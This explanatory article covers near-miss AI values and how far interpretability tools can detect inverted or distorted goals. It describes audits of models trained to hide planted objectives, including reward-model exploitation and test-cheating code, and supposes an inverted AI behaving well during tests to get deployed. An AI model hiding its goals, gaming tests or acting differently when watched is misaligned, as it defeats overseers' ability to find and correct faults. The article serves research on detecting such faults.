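# Whether interpretability prevents or enables near-miss values in AI systems

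## Near-miss values and the tools for reading and changing them

In research on AI risk, a near miss is an AI system whose goals refer to what humans value but get it slightly wrong, or exactly backwards. Such a system could cause far more suffering than one that is indifferent to people, and the result could be worse than human extinction. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could either reduce or increase this danger. Researchers who can read a model's values may find the fault before the model is deployed. But people who can read a value can often change it too, and they could change it for the worse, by accident or on purpose.

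### Outcomes worse than extinction

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that a civilization could meet a fate worse than extinction, which most writing on AI catastrophe treats as the worst case. They draw an analogy to a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority of whom rated some conditions, such as dependence on a feeding tube, as worse than death. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

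The word "astronomical" is close to literal here. The estimates they cite allow for 10²⁵ minds around a single star and for the settlement of tens of millions of galaxies, so even a small fraction of lives in hellish conditions would outweigh everything in history. It follows that an s-risk doesn't require a future that is bad on balance. A mostly happy galaxy with a tormented minority would qualify. (Sotala and Gloor have a separate term, "net suffering outcome", for a world where miserable lives outnumber happy ones.)

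Nobody has direct evidence of how likely any of this is, and very few agents want suffering for its own sake. According to the *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing s-risks, the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Near misses are interesting because they could lead a system to aim at suffering even though its makers wanted the opposite.

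### Wide misses and near misses

Nearly all the goals an AI could have are unrelated to human welfare. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that turns everything within its reach into paperclips. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, contrasts this kind of failure, a wide miss, with a near miss.

A wide miss could still involve a great deal of suffering. Gloor (2016) suggests in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that the AI might run worker programs that can suffer, or simulate the evolution of life in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain. This suffering would be a by-product, because an AI with the goal of making paperclips would create minds only where they help it make more paperclips. A near miss can make minds part of the goal itself. In Gloor's example, an AI's makers try to specify sentient beings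 and good conditions for them but make a mistake, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that most failures to give an AI the intended goals would produce a system with no particular interest in causing suffering, because most possible goals ignore it. But a training process that almost succeeds makes the system's decisions depend on suffering, and a fairly small error might then be enough to make the AI seek suffering instead of avoiding it.

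Tomasik uses "near miss" to mean an attempt at alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend) that falls just short of success and causes enormous harm because it came so close. The term can mislead because in accident prevention it means nearly the opposite, an incident in which nobody got hurt but somebody easily could have.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik gives two examples, both of which he considers oversimplified. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values as a utility function V, which assigns every possible future a number, with higher numbers for better futures. For the example, he assumes that humanity has a single coherent V. Humans tell the AI to maximize V, but something flips a sign and the AI maximizes −V instead.

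Suppose V assigns 100 to a flourishing world, 0 to an empty one and −100 to a world of torment. Under −V, the scores are −100, 0 and 100, so the AI works towards torment as skilfully as it would have worked towards flourishing. The empty world, which is roughly what a paperclip maximizer would leave, scores 0 under both.

SignFlip becomes worse as V captures what people care about more accurately, because −V then more closely matches what they dread. In Tomasik's example, if campaigners persuaded humanity to include concern for insects in V, a flipped AI would have a reason to torment ants and cockroaches as well.

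A cosmic ray striking a memory chip could flip the sign, but error-correcting memory can deal with that. Tomasik finds human sign errors slightly more worrying, and remembers physics problems he got right except for a minus sign. Sanity checks would help, as would having independent teams specify the same function. He also cites a real case from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a warning email that appeared to come from Google. Charles Delavan answered that it was "legitimate", and the attackers got into Podesta's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". That reply would have been harmless, as would gibberish.

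In MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask their AI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible, and the AI tries to do so. But its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds are abnormal in ways that cause depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind here than in SignFlip because the AI isn't optimizing for suffering, though a universe full of mentally ill minds would still be terrifying.

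The two examples illustrate two kinds of fault. SignFlip is an inversion, in which the system has the right value with the wrong sign and so promotes what it should prevent. MisconfiguredMinds is a distortion, in which the sign is right but the content of the value is wrong. Distortions can also affect values other than happiness. Sotala and Gloor discuss such cases under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "flawed realization". They note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record and gave too much weight to such attitudes could rank propriety above pain relief.

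It is far from settled whether near misses as a class are worse than wide misses, and Tomasik has no firm opinion. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the worst agonies, such as physical torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate a creature in unbearable pain whenever the computation was useful. A near-miss AI with a muddled idea of sentience might also create fewer sentient beings than a well-aligned one. So the case for special concern about near misses rests mostly on inversions and closely related failures, which could be bad enough to make near misses worse in expectation even if such failures are unlikely.

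### Reading a concept from a model's activations

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, and whatever they learn is distributed over billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. No current AI stores its values in a labelled file, so anyone who wants to check whether a value has the wrong sign has to locate it first.

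Researchers usually look in the model's activations. A language model handles text in small pieces, called tokens, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example.

Suppose a researcher wants to find how this imaginary three-number model represents happiness. She feeds it stories about happy characters and averages the activations, which gives (3, 1, 2). The activations for stories about many different emotions average (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, 0, 1). This is a concept direction, and the model's activation tends to move along it as a text gets happier.

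A probe uses the direction to read new text. A message arrives from a parent whose daughter has just taken her first steps, and the model's activation is (2, 1, 1). The probe multiplies this list by the concept direction, entry by entry, and adds the results, an operation that mathematicians call the inner product:

(2 × 2) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 5

Another message, from someone whose dog died that morning, has the activation (−1, 2, 0), and the same sum gives −2. A cut-off anywhere between −2 and 5 turns the probe into a yes-or-no test for happiness. A common variant, which appears in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), adds a constant to the inner product and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

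Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did much the same with a real system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers also removed from them the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

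A probe like this might detect little more than cheerful vocabulary. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a check that keeps the words the same and changes only a number. A user says they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" goes up and the reading for "calm" goes down.

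The readings also track the model's preferences, which brings them closer to its values. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The activity "be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that registered strongly on the "blissful" direction tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that registered strongly on "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They can also use these directions to steer the model, adding one to its activations to strengthen the concept in its behaviour or subtracting it to weaken the concept.

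The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version, in which models represent every concept this way, is false for some models. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version, in which models represent some concepts this way, and practical work needs only this version. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), for instance, assumes an approximately linear structure that is stable enough to support reliable interventions.

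Probes have two limits that matter for near misses. A researcher needs labelled examples of a concept to build a probe for it, so probes find only concepts that someone thought to look for, which may not include a subtly damaged idea of happiness. Probes also detect correlation, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. They recommend treating a probe's result as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model.

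### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can avoid having to name a concept in advance by breaking the activations into parts and checking what each part responds to. The obvious parts are the individual entries in the list, or "neurons", but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

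A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network meant to undo the mixing. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the original activation from the few that aren't zero. In the three-number model, the message about the daughter's first steps had the activation (2, 1, 1). A sparse autoencoder with ten features might rebuild it from two, the happiness direction (2, 0, 1) and a direction that responds to small children (0, 1, 0), with the other eight at zero.

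Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Training adjusts it to make the following quantity small, where z is the activation, ẑ is the rebuilt version and h is the list of features:

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of the active features, and the constant α sets how heavily that sum is penalized. A larger α makes explanations shorter and easier to interpret but less accurate. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, often by looking at the texts that activate it most, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. They found a feature for "sycophantic praise" in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and one for the idea that humans have flaws in OpenAI's GPT-4.

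Autoencoders leave out much of the information in a model's activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one. Finding no malign value among the features is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

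### White-box and black-box methods

Probes and sparse autoencoders are white-box methods, which means they use the model's internals. Outsiders can apply them only if the developer publishes those internals or gives outsiders access. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. The tester asks the model questions or sets it tasks, then judges the responses.

Access to a model's internals can change the result of a bias audit. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) tested language models for bias in four simulated settings: criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. Their black-box test changed the wording that marks a person's group, such as gender, and often found little bias. When they altered the corresponding concept inside the model, they often found that its decisions depended substantially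 on that concept.

A model can also hold information that it doesn't reveal. In an example from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a user asks a model what the user's gender is, which the model is keeping secret. The model refuses to answer, but its activations during the refusal carry strong signals for "female".

An inverted AI could be even harder to catch by questioning. A system that maximizes −V contains an accurate V, so it could correctly answer any question about what people value. Tomasik similarly observes that such an AI would surely come to understand what humans had intended, and that the question is whether it would care. Probes and sparse autoencoders examine the system's internals, so they might find what its answers leave out. Can they catch a near miss before anyone deploys the system? And does the ability to find and change a value make an inversion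 easier to cause?

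## What a check of a model's values has to establish

Suppose a probe finds an accurate concept of happiness inside a model. This would show that the model can tell happy people from unhappy ones, but not that it acts to make anyone happy.

A language model learns what people care about because it can't predict their writing well otherwise, and it would learn this whatever goals it ended up with. Testing its understanding of human values therefore doesn't establish what it wants. Similarly, a con artist who preys on lonely widowers understands loneliness very well and uses that understanding to take their money, so quizzing him about loneliness wouldn't expose him. A model wants something, in the sense that matters for safety, if it reliably chooses actions that bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

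To conclude that a model pursues an intended value, an auditor has to show that the model represents the value, that this representation drives its behaviour, that it drives behaviour toward the value rather than away from it, and that its content matches what people mean by the value. The table applies these four tests to the systems from the previous section.

| System | Represents the value | Value drives behaviour | Right sign | Right content |
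|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer (wide miss) | Probably | Only as a means | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise |
| SignFlip (inversion) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MisconfiguredMinds (distortion) | Yes, roughly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aligned AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A paperclip maximizer might use its knowledge of human values to manipulate people, but none of its goals refers to those values. A near miss passes more of the tests because its goals do refer to human values, but passing three of the four tests doesn't make a system mostly safe. An auditor who stopped after the second test would reject the paperclip maximizer and approve SignFlip, which is the worst system in the table.

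The same thing happens between people. In an example on the website Reducing Suffering, an animal advocate named Anthony persuades Briana to care about suffering. She notices how much animals suffer in the wild, decides that the best remedy is less wilderness, and campaigns to shrink the habitats Anthony wanted to protect. Briana would pass almost any test of whether she cares about animals, but she is a greater threat to Anthony's goal than someone with no interest in animals would be.

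### Whether the model represents the value

The usual evidence is a probe that works on texts it wasn't built from. But the probe, or the model itself, may be tracking something that merely tends to accompany the value.

Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, found signs of this with child safety. They gave six models requests that raised child-safety concerns, some with recognizable cues of harm and some without. The models went wrong much more often when the cues were missing, by 80 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 54 for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a single word associated with harm made most of the models safer. Evidence from the models' internals also suggested that their child-safety reasoning depends partly on associations with particular words.

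A probe built from examples full of those words could have the same weakness, which is why checks like the Tylenol one are useful.

Exams are also weaker evidence than they look. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that developers often test models with exams written for people. A teacher can infer from a good mark that a student understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it only in certain ways. If a model can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, it may get the same mark without understanding it. A perfect score on an ethics exam therefore doesn't establish what the model's concept of harm covers.

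### Whether the value drives behaviour

A direction that detects a value accurately can be poor at controlling it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize when a model's response expressed a given value. The probes had an F1 score of about 0.95, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But steering the model with the probes' directions had weaker effects than steering it with a simple difference between two averages. Some directions that detect a concept even suppress it when researchers add them.

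To find out whether a representation affects a model's choices, an auditor has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see whether the choices change. Steering the model this way shows that the representation can change behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it. To check that, the auditor would also need to weaken the representation during normal use and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A model could use an accurate concept of happiness to answer questions and a cruder one to make decisions, and an auditor who checked only the accurate one would miss the fault.

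A further complication, and the main subject of Han and colleagues' work, is that a model can express a value because of what it learned in training or because someone has just told it to. To compare the two, they used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power and tradition. They collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had models respond under two conditions. In one, the model had no special instructions, and in the other, its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) included an instruction to prioritize a particular value.

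For each condition, another model sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations. This gave two directions per value, an intrinsic one from the uninstructed responses and a prompted one from the instructed ones.

The two directions overlapped, so the researchers removed the overlap to see what effect each had alone. For example, in two dimensions, if the intrinsic direction is (2, 1) and the prompted one is (3, 0), removing the part of the intrinsic direction that lies along the prompted one leaves (0, 1).

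They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a questionnaire that Schwartz designed for people, with answers on a six-point scale. On average across ten values and five languages, the intrinsic directions raised the target value's score by 1.74 points and the prompted directions by 2.21. With the overlap removed, the intrinsic directions raised it by only 0.47 points and the prompted directions by 1.62.

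Most of the intrinsic effect therefore came from the part the two directions share. The part found only in the prompted directions was similar for all ten values and made the models more likely to follow instructions in general, including those their safety training would normally lead them to refuse.

If an auditor tells a model to be benevolent and then measures its activations, some of what she finds will reflect obedience to the instruction. She could leave out the instruction, but some of the same activations occur both when a model expresses a value unprompted and when it plays a role, so finding them doesn't show which the model is doing.

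The experiments provide good evidence that these directions affect behaviour. Steering towards power also increased power-seeking and ethical violations on MACHIAVELLI, a test based on text adventure games, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. But "intrinsic" here means only that nobody asked for the value. Questionnaires and written answers to dilemmas can't establish that a model would pursue benevolence over a long project, or when it conflicted with another goal.

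### Whether the sign is right

A probe for human values would give the same readings in an AI that maximizes them and in one that minimizes them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour can't distinguish the two without further assumptions.

Their subject is an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by observing her. They describe the person with a reward function R, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, a complete account of what she does in every situation:

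p(R) = π

Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Give this planner the reversed reward function:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both an agent's values and the way it pursues them leaves its behaviour unchanged. A grandmother who phones her grandson every Sunday might enjoy the calls and act sensibly, or she might hate them and always do the opposite of what would get her what she wants. Both explanations predict every call she will ever make, so observing more calls can't show which is correct.

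Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the second account is only slightly more complex than the first by this measure, even though most people would reject it as absurdly complicated. Some of the simplest accounts are even less plausible. In one, the grandmother wants nothing and just happens to make phone calls. A realistic account of her forgetfulness and her affections takes more code.

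(The result depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the true account is very short, so the argument covers only "reasonable" languages, and nobody has a precise definition of those.)

People can work out what others want, often correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about how others plan, and that an AI would need such assumptions too. Without them, an AI could learn the opposite of human values, and nothing it observed would contradict what it had learned.

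The same algebra applies to an auditor watching an AI, though she is in a somewhat better position because a competent system's achievements are evidence of its goals. A program that keeps winning at chess, for example, is evidently not aiming to lose and failing every time. But a competent system with inverted values might also infer that behaving well during tests would get it deployed, in which case its good behaviour would be consistent with either the intended values or their inverse.

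An auditor can test the sign by strengthening the model's internal representation of a value in connection with one option and seeing whether the model becomes more or less likely to choose that option. In the Claude study from the previous section, the readings for "blissful" and "hostile" both correlated with the model's preferences with the right sign, at least in hypothetical choices between short descriptions.

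### The pointers problem

Checking the content of a value requires something to compare it with, and *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) explains why it is hard to say what that should be.

People mostly care about things they can't observe directly and have to infer, which statisticians call latent variables. A smile is visible, but the happiness behind it has to be inferred, and the smile might be forced. People also care about how things really are rather than how they seem. A mother whose son went missing ten years ago wants him to be alive and well, and falsely convincing her that he is wouldn't give her what she wants, even if she never found out.

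Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which things in the world, or in another agent's model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model. The problem includes defining "correspond." Some latent variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person may want real ghosts to be happy, and it isn't clear what an AI should do for her if there are none.

One of his examples is close to a near miss. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of the worlds a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but it rarely appears in the pictures. People give low ranks to the few worlds where they notice mass graves, usually in a news broadcast. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news, which would be consistent with every ranking it had received.

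In a follow-up post with the same main title, Abram Demski (2021) uses the example of depression. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as one underlying condition. An AI that understood those problems in detail might have no single variable for depression, so a researcher looking for one would find nothing. If the AI tried to serve people's wish to end depression, it might just convince them that depression was cured.

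Demski thinks people need good reason to believe that an AI's estimates track the thing they care about, even if the AI doesn't share their concept of it. Similarly, a patient might trust an excellent psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed he is more than his own. This standard is easier to meet than an exact match, but the estimates have to stay accurate when a powerful system optimizes for them. Demski assumes Goodhart's law, which here means that an approximate version of a value is almost never good enough under such optimization.

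Probes have the same problem, because people can only label examples they can see or imagine. A probe for happiness could agree with human judgement on every story ever written and still miss the fault in MisconfiguredMinds, which would appear only in kinds of mind that nobody has yet built or described.

Comparisons with human judgement can still catch cruder mismatches. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) measured how close each action lay, inside the model, to the typical example of its moral category, and compared this with people's judgements of how typical the action was. The best rank correlations stayed below 0.55 for every model and category, where 1 would mean that the model and the people ordered the actions identically.

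Checking one model against another doesn't help much, because if they share a distorted concept, their agreement will make it look sound. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models associated abstract concepts with different kinds of experience than people did, and agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other. Frontier models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

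### Enthusiasm and dishonesty

In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) measured distortions in how LLMs interpret ordinary words. They wanted to know, for example, how asking for an "enthusiastic" article changes a model's output beyond the high energy a user expects.

The researchers first calculated, for each word, how the model's representation of a plain request would have to change to make the "enthusiastic" or "witty" version of the output more likely. They averaged these changes over 100 requests to get one direction per word. Then they compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The result is like a thesaurus that lists pairs of words with similar effects on the model's output.

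The researchers built a second thesaurus from human expectations. Annotators judged 1,260 pairs, answering questions such as whether they would expect a text to become more disrespectful when it was edited to be more professional. The researchers kept a pair only if all three annotators who saw it agreed. They also made a cheaper version with GPT-4 in place of the annotators. Each conflict between the model's thesaurus and the expected one gave them a possible distortion to test.

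For each new request for an essay, letter, report or similar text, the model wrote a plain version and one that it was told to make "maximally" enthusiastic (or witty, or playful). Jones and colleagues call this "steering", but they changed only the prompt, not the activations. GPT-4 then judged which version had more of the unwanted quality.

GPT-4 judged Llama 3 8B's enthusiastic version more dishonest in 97 of 100 cases. In an article on the latest findings from the James Webb Space Telescope, the enthusiastic version presented water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars as a startling discovery, though astronomers have known about it for decades. Asking for humour made the model's writing more inaccurate in all 100 cases, and asking for playfulness made it more harmful in 95.

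The 97% figure means only that the enthusiastic text was nearly always the more dishonest of the two, and the difference could be slight exaggeration. GPT-4 was a reasonable judge: on 200 examples covering two pairs of words, it agreed with the majority of three annotators 84% of the time, compared with 91% for individual annotators. The clashes also helped predict the unwanted effect. Among the pairs found by comparing Llama 3's thesaurus with the annotators' expectations, 57% produced the effect in at least nine cases out of ten, compared with 10% of the pairs the researchers chose without using the thesaurus.

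The finding most directly relevant to near misses concerns Constitutional AI, a method in which a model edits its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on the edited versions. Jones and colleagues had Mistral 7B edit answers to ethical questions to fit phrases from the principles Anthropic wrote for Claude. Editing for the "value of freedom" made the answers more manipulative in 85% of cases and more unethical in 63%. A model trained on those edits would learn a meaning of freedom that its developers did not intend.

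Other principles did better. When Mistral edited answers using the principle "discourage cruelty", GPT-4 judged the original more unethical in 59 cases and the edited version more unethical in 10, with no clear difference in the rest.

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are small and now quite old. The experiment measures what a model produces when someone asks for as much as possible of the quality a word names, and doesn't show whether either model has goals. But a developer who specifies a value in words depends on the model to interpret them, and another AI may not notice if the model gets them wrong. Jones and colleagues warn that an AI giving feedback during training might see dishonest text, judge it suitably enthusiastic, and reward it.

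### Schwartz's circle of values

Another way to check content is to examine how values relate to one another. Schwartz's theory, based on surveys from many countries, arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together in the same person, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) asked whether the directions that researchers use to steer models have the same arrangement.

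The version of the circle used here has 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart. The theory predicts that the similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Caring for the people close to you is one step from concern for equality and justice, so their predicted similarity is cos 18°, or 0.95. Tradition is five steps (90 degrees) from caring, which gives 0. Dominance over other people is ten steps (180 degrees) from caring, which gives −1. The predictions for all pairs form a 20-by-20 table, the theoretical similarity matrix.

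To get the matching table for a model, the researchers collected questions with two answers each, one expressing a value and one neutral. They derived a steering direction for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 from each, and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Then they ranked the pairs in both tables by similarity and compared the rankings.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has only learned to predict text, the best method reached a rank correlation of 0.51, far above chance but a long way from a faithful copy of the circle. The same method reached 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to act as an assistant and is the kind of model most people use. All the methods did worse after instruction tuning, but it isn't clear whether the model's values had become less orderly or just harder to read this way.

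The choice of method mattered even more. The method that scored 0.51 uses sparse autoencoder features and derives its directions from differences between activations. Another method, OPT, searches for any direction that makes the desired answers more likely. It scored 0.11, which could easily be chance. Yet the two were almost equally good at changing the model's choices in a test with two options per question. The first increased the share of answers that fitted the target value by 10.0 percentage points, and OPT by 9.6.

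OPT did poorly on a transfer test, in which Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model towards each value in turn and measured the effect on the other 19, giving 380 combinations. They corrected for some values being easier to move than others. If steering towards caring really strengthens caring, concern for equality should rise with it and dominance should fall. Methods whose directions resembled the circle mostly produced this pattern, but OPT and similar methods produced almost none of it, probably because they had found a shortcut to the right answers. Someone who edited a value and tested only that value would have trouble telling the two kinds of method apart.

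Han and colleagues also found the circle in the part that their intrinsic and prompted directions share, but not in the differences between them. This supports the idea that the shared part carries the meaning of a value.

None of this shows that a model holds the values in question. A model trained on a large amount of human writing will have learned which values go together, just as it will have learned which countries share a border. The circle was clearest in a base model, which has had no training to act as an assistant. This fits knowledge of values better than commitment to them.

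If a single value were reversed, the similarity matrix would show it, because a reversed caring direction would land next to dominance. But if all 20 directions were reversed, every cosine similarity would stay the same, because the minus signs cancel as they do in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. A model like SignFlip could therefore match Schwartz's circle perfectly. The transfer test would detect reversed directions, since steering towards caring would then reduce caring. However, it measures how a model responds to steering, so it can't show what the model would pursue without it. Nobody knows the true goals of the models in these experiments, which is why some researchers plant a goal in a model and see whether auditors can find it.

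## Audits of models with planted goals

A researcher who plants a goal in a model knows what an auditor should find, so she can check whether the auditor's answer is right. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. When the auditors don't know what the fault is, the exercise is called an auditing game.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

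In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams of people to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the teams succeeded.

The model in the auditing game aimed to get high scores from reward models, including by exploiting their errors. Developers often ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate the ratings, because it can score far more answers than people can. The imitation is imperfect, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the errors. Sheshadri and colleagues illustrate such errors with a fictional news report in which reward models across the industry give high scores to things that users dislike, and people share AI-written recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't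 belong.

This objective mildly distorts human preferences. A reward model's scores mostly follow what people like, so a system that pursues high scores has a goal that refers to human preferences but specifies them slightly incorrectly.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoders were among the tools used in the auditing game, and that teams identified the planted objective by inspecting which features were active. The game also introduced a black-box technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

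Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one model. People also can't play the game again once they know the answer, whereas AI agents can. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one of several agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of models to compare auditing tools. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They trained one version on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour. They trained the other on 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional tests of a model called PRISM-4 that had the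 behaviour, then told this version that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models confessed when asked directly, which made them poor stand-ins for a model with something to hide. So the researchers trained them not to confess. The milder method used example conversations in which the model did not reveal its planted behaviour, and the stricter method also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models.

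The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens of investigation, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

With prefilling, the agent chooses the opening words of the target's reply, and the target continues from there. With user sampling, the target writes the user's message. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of these three tools came in a plain version and a version with a helper model, which wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

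| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. These helped mainly with models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On the matching models trained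 on conversations, it stayed at about 34%. With the stricter training against confession, agents with white-box tools did worse than agents with none, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained models.

Text completion with a helper did best on the document-trained models, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time. This is probably due more to the models than to the tool, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault will tend to write more of them when given an open-ended prompt. An AI that acquired a bad value by accident would have no such documents to reproduce.

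The hardest targets were those trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession. Agents found these targets' behaviours 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

### Evidence that agents didn't use

A white-box tool can make a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user brought up specific legislation. On the document-trained version with the milder training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent noticed active features for AI governance and criticism of governments, asked the model about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

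More often, a tool produced good evidence but the agent's success rate hardly changed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill a reply, they tended to choose words that the target would probably have said anyway. The helper model mattered so much because it did the work that the agents neglected.

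Some tools also misled agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents spent their time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with no tool. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation.

Finally, recognizing evidence for a known fault is easier than working out the fault from the evidence. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests and did nothing else. The sparse autoencoder turned up an excellent clue, a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents followed it up with general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

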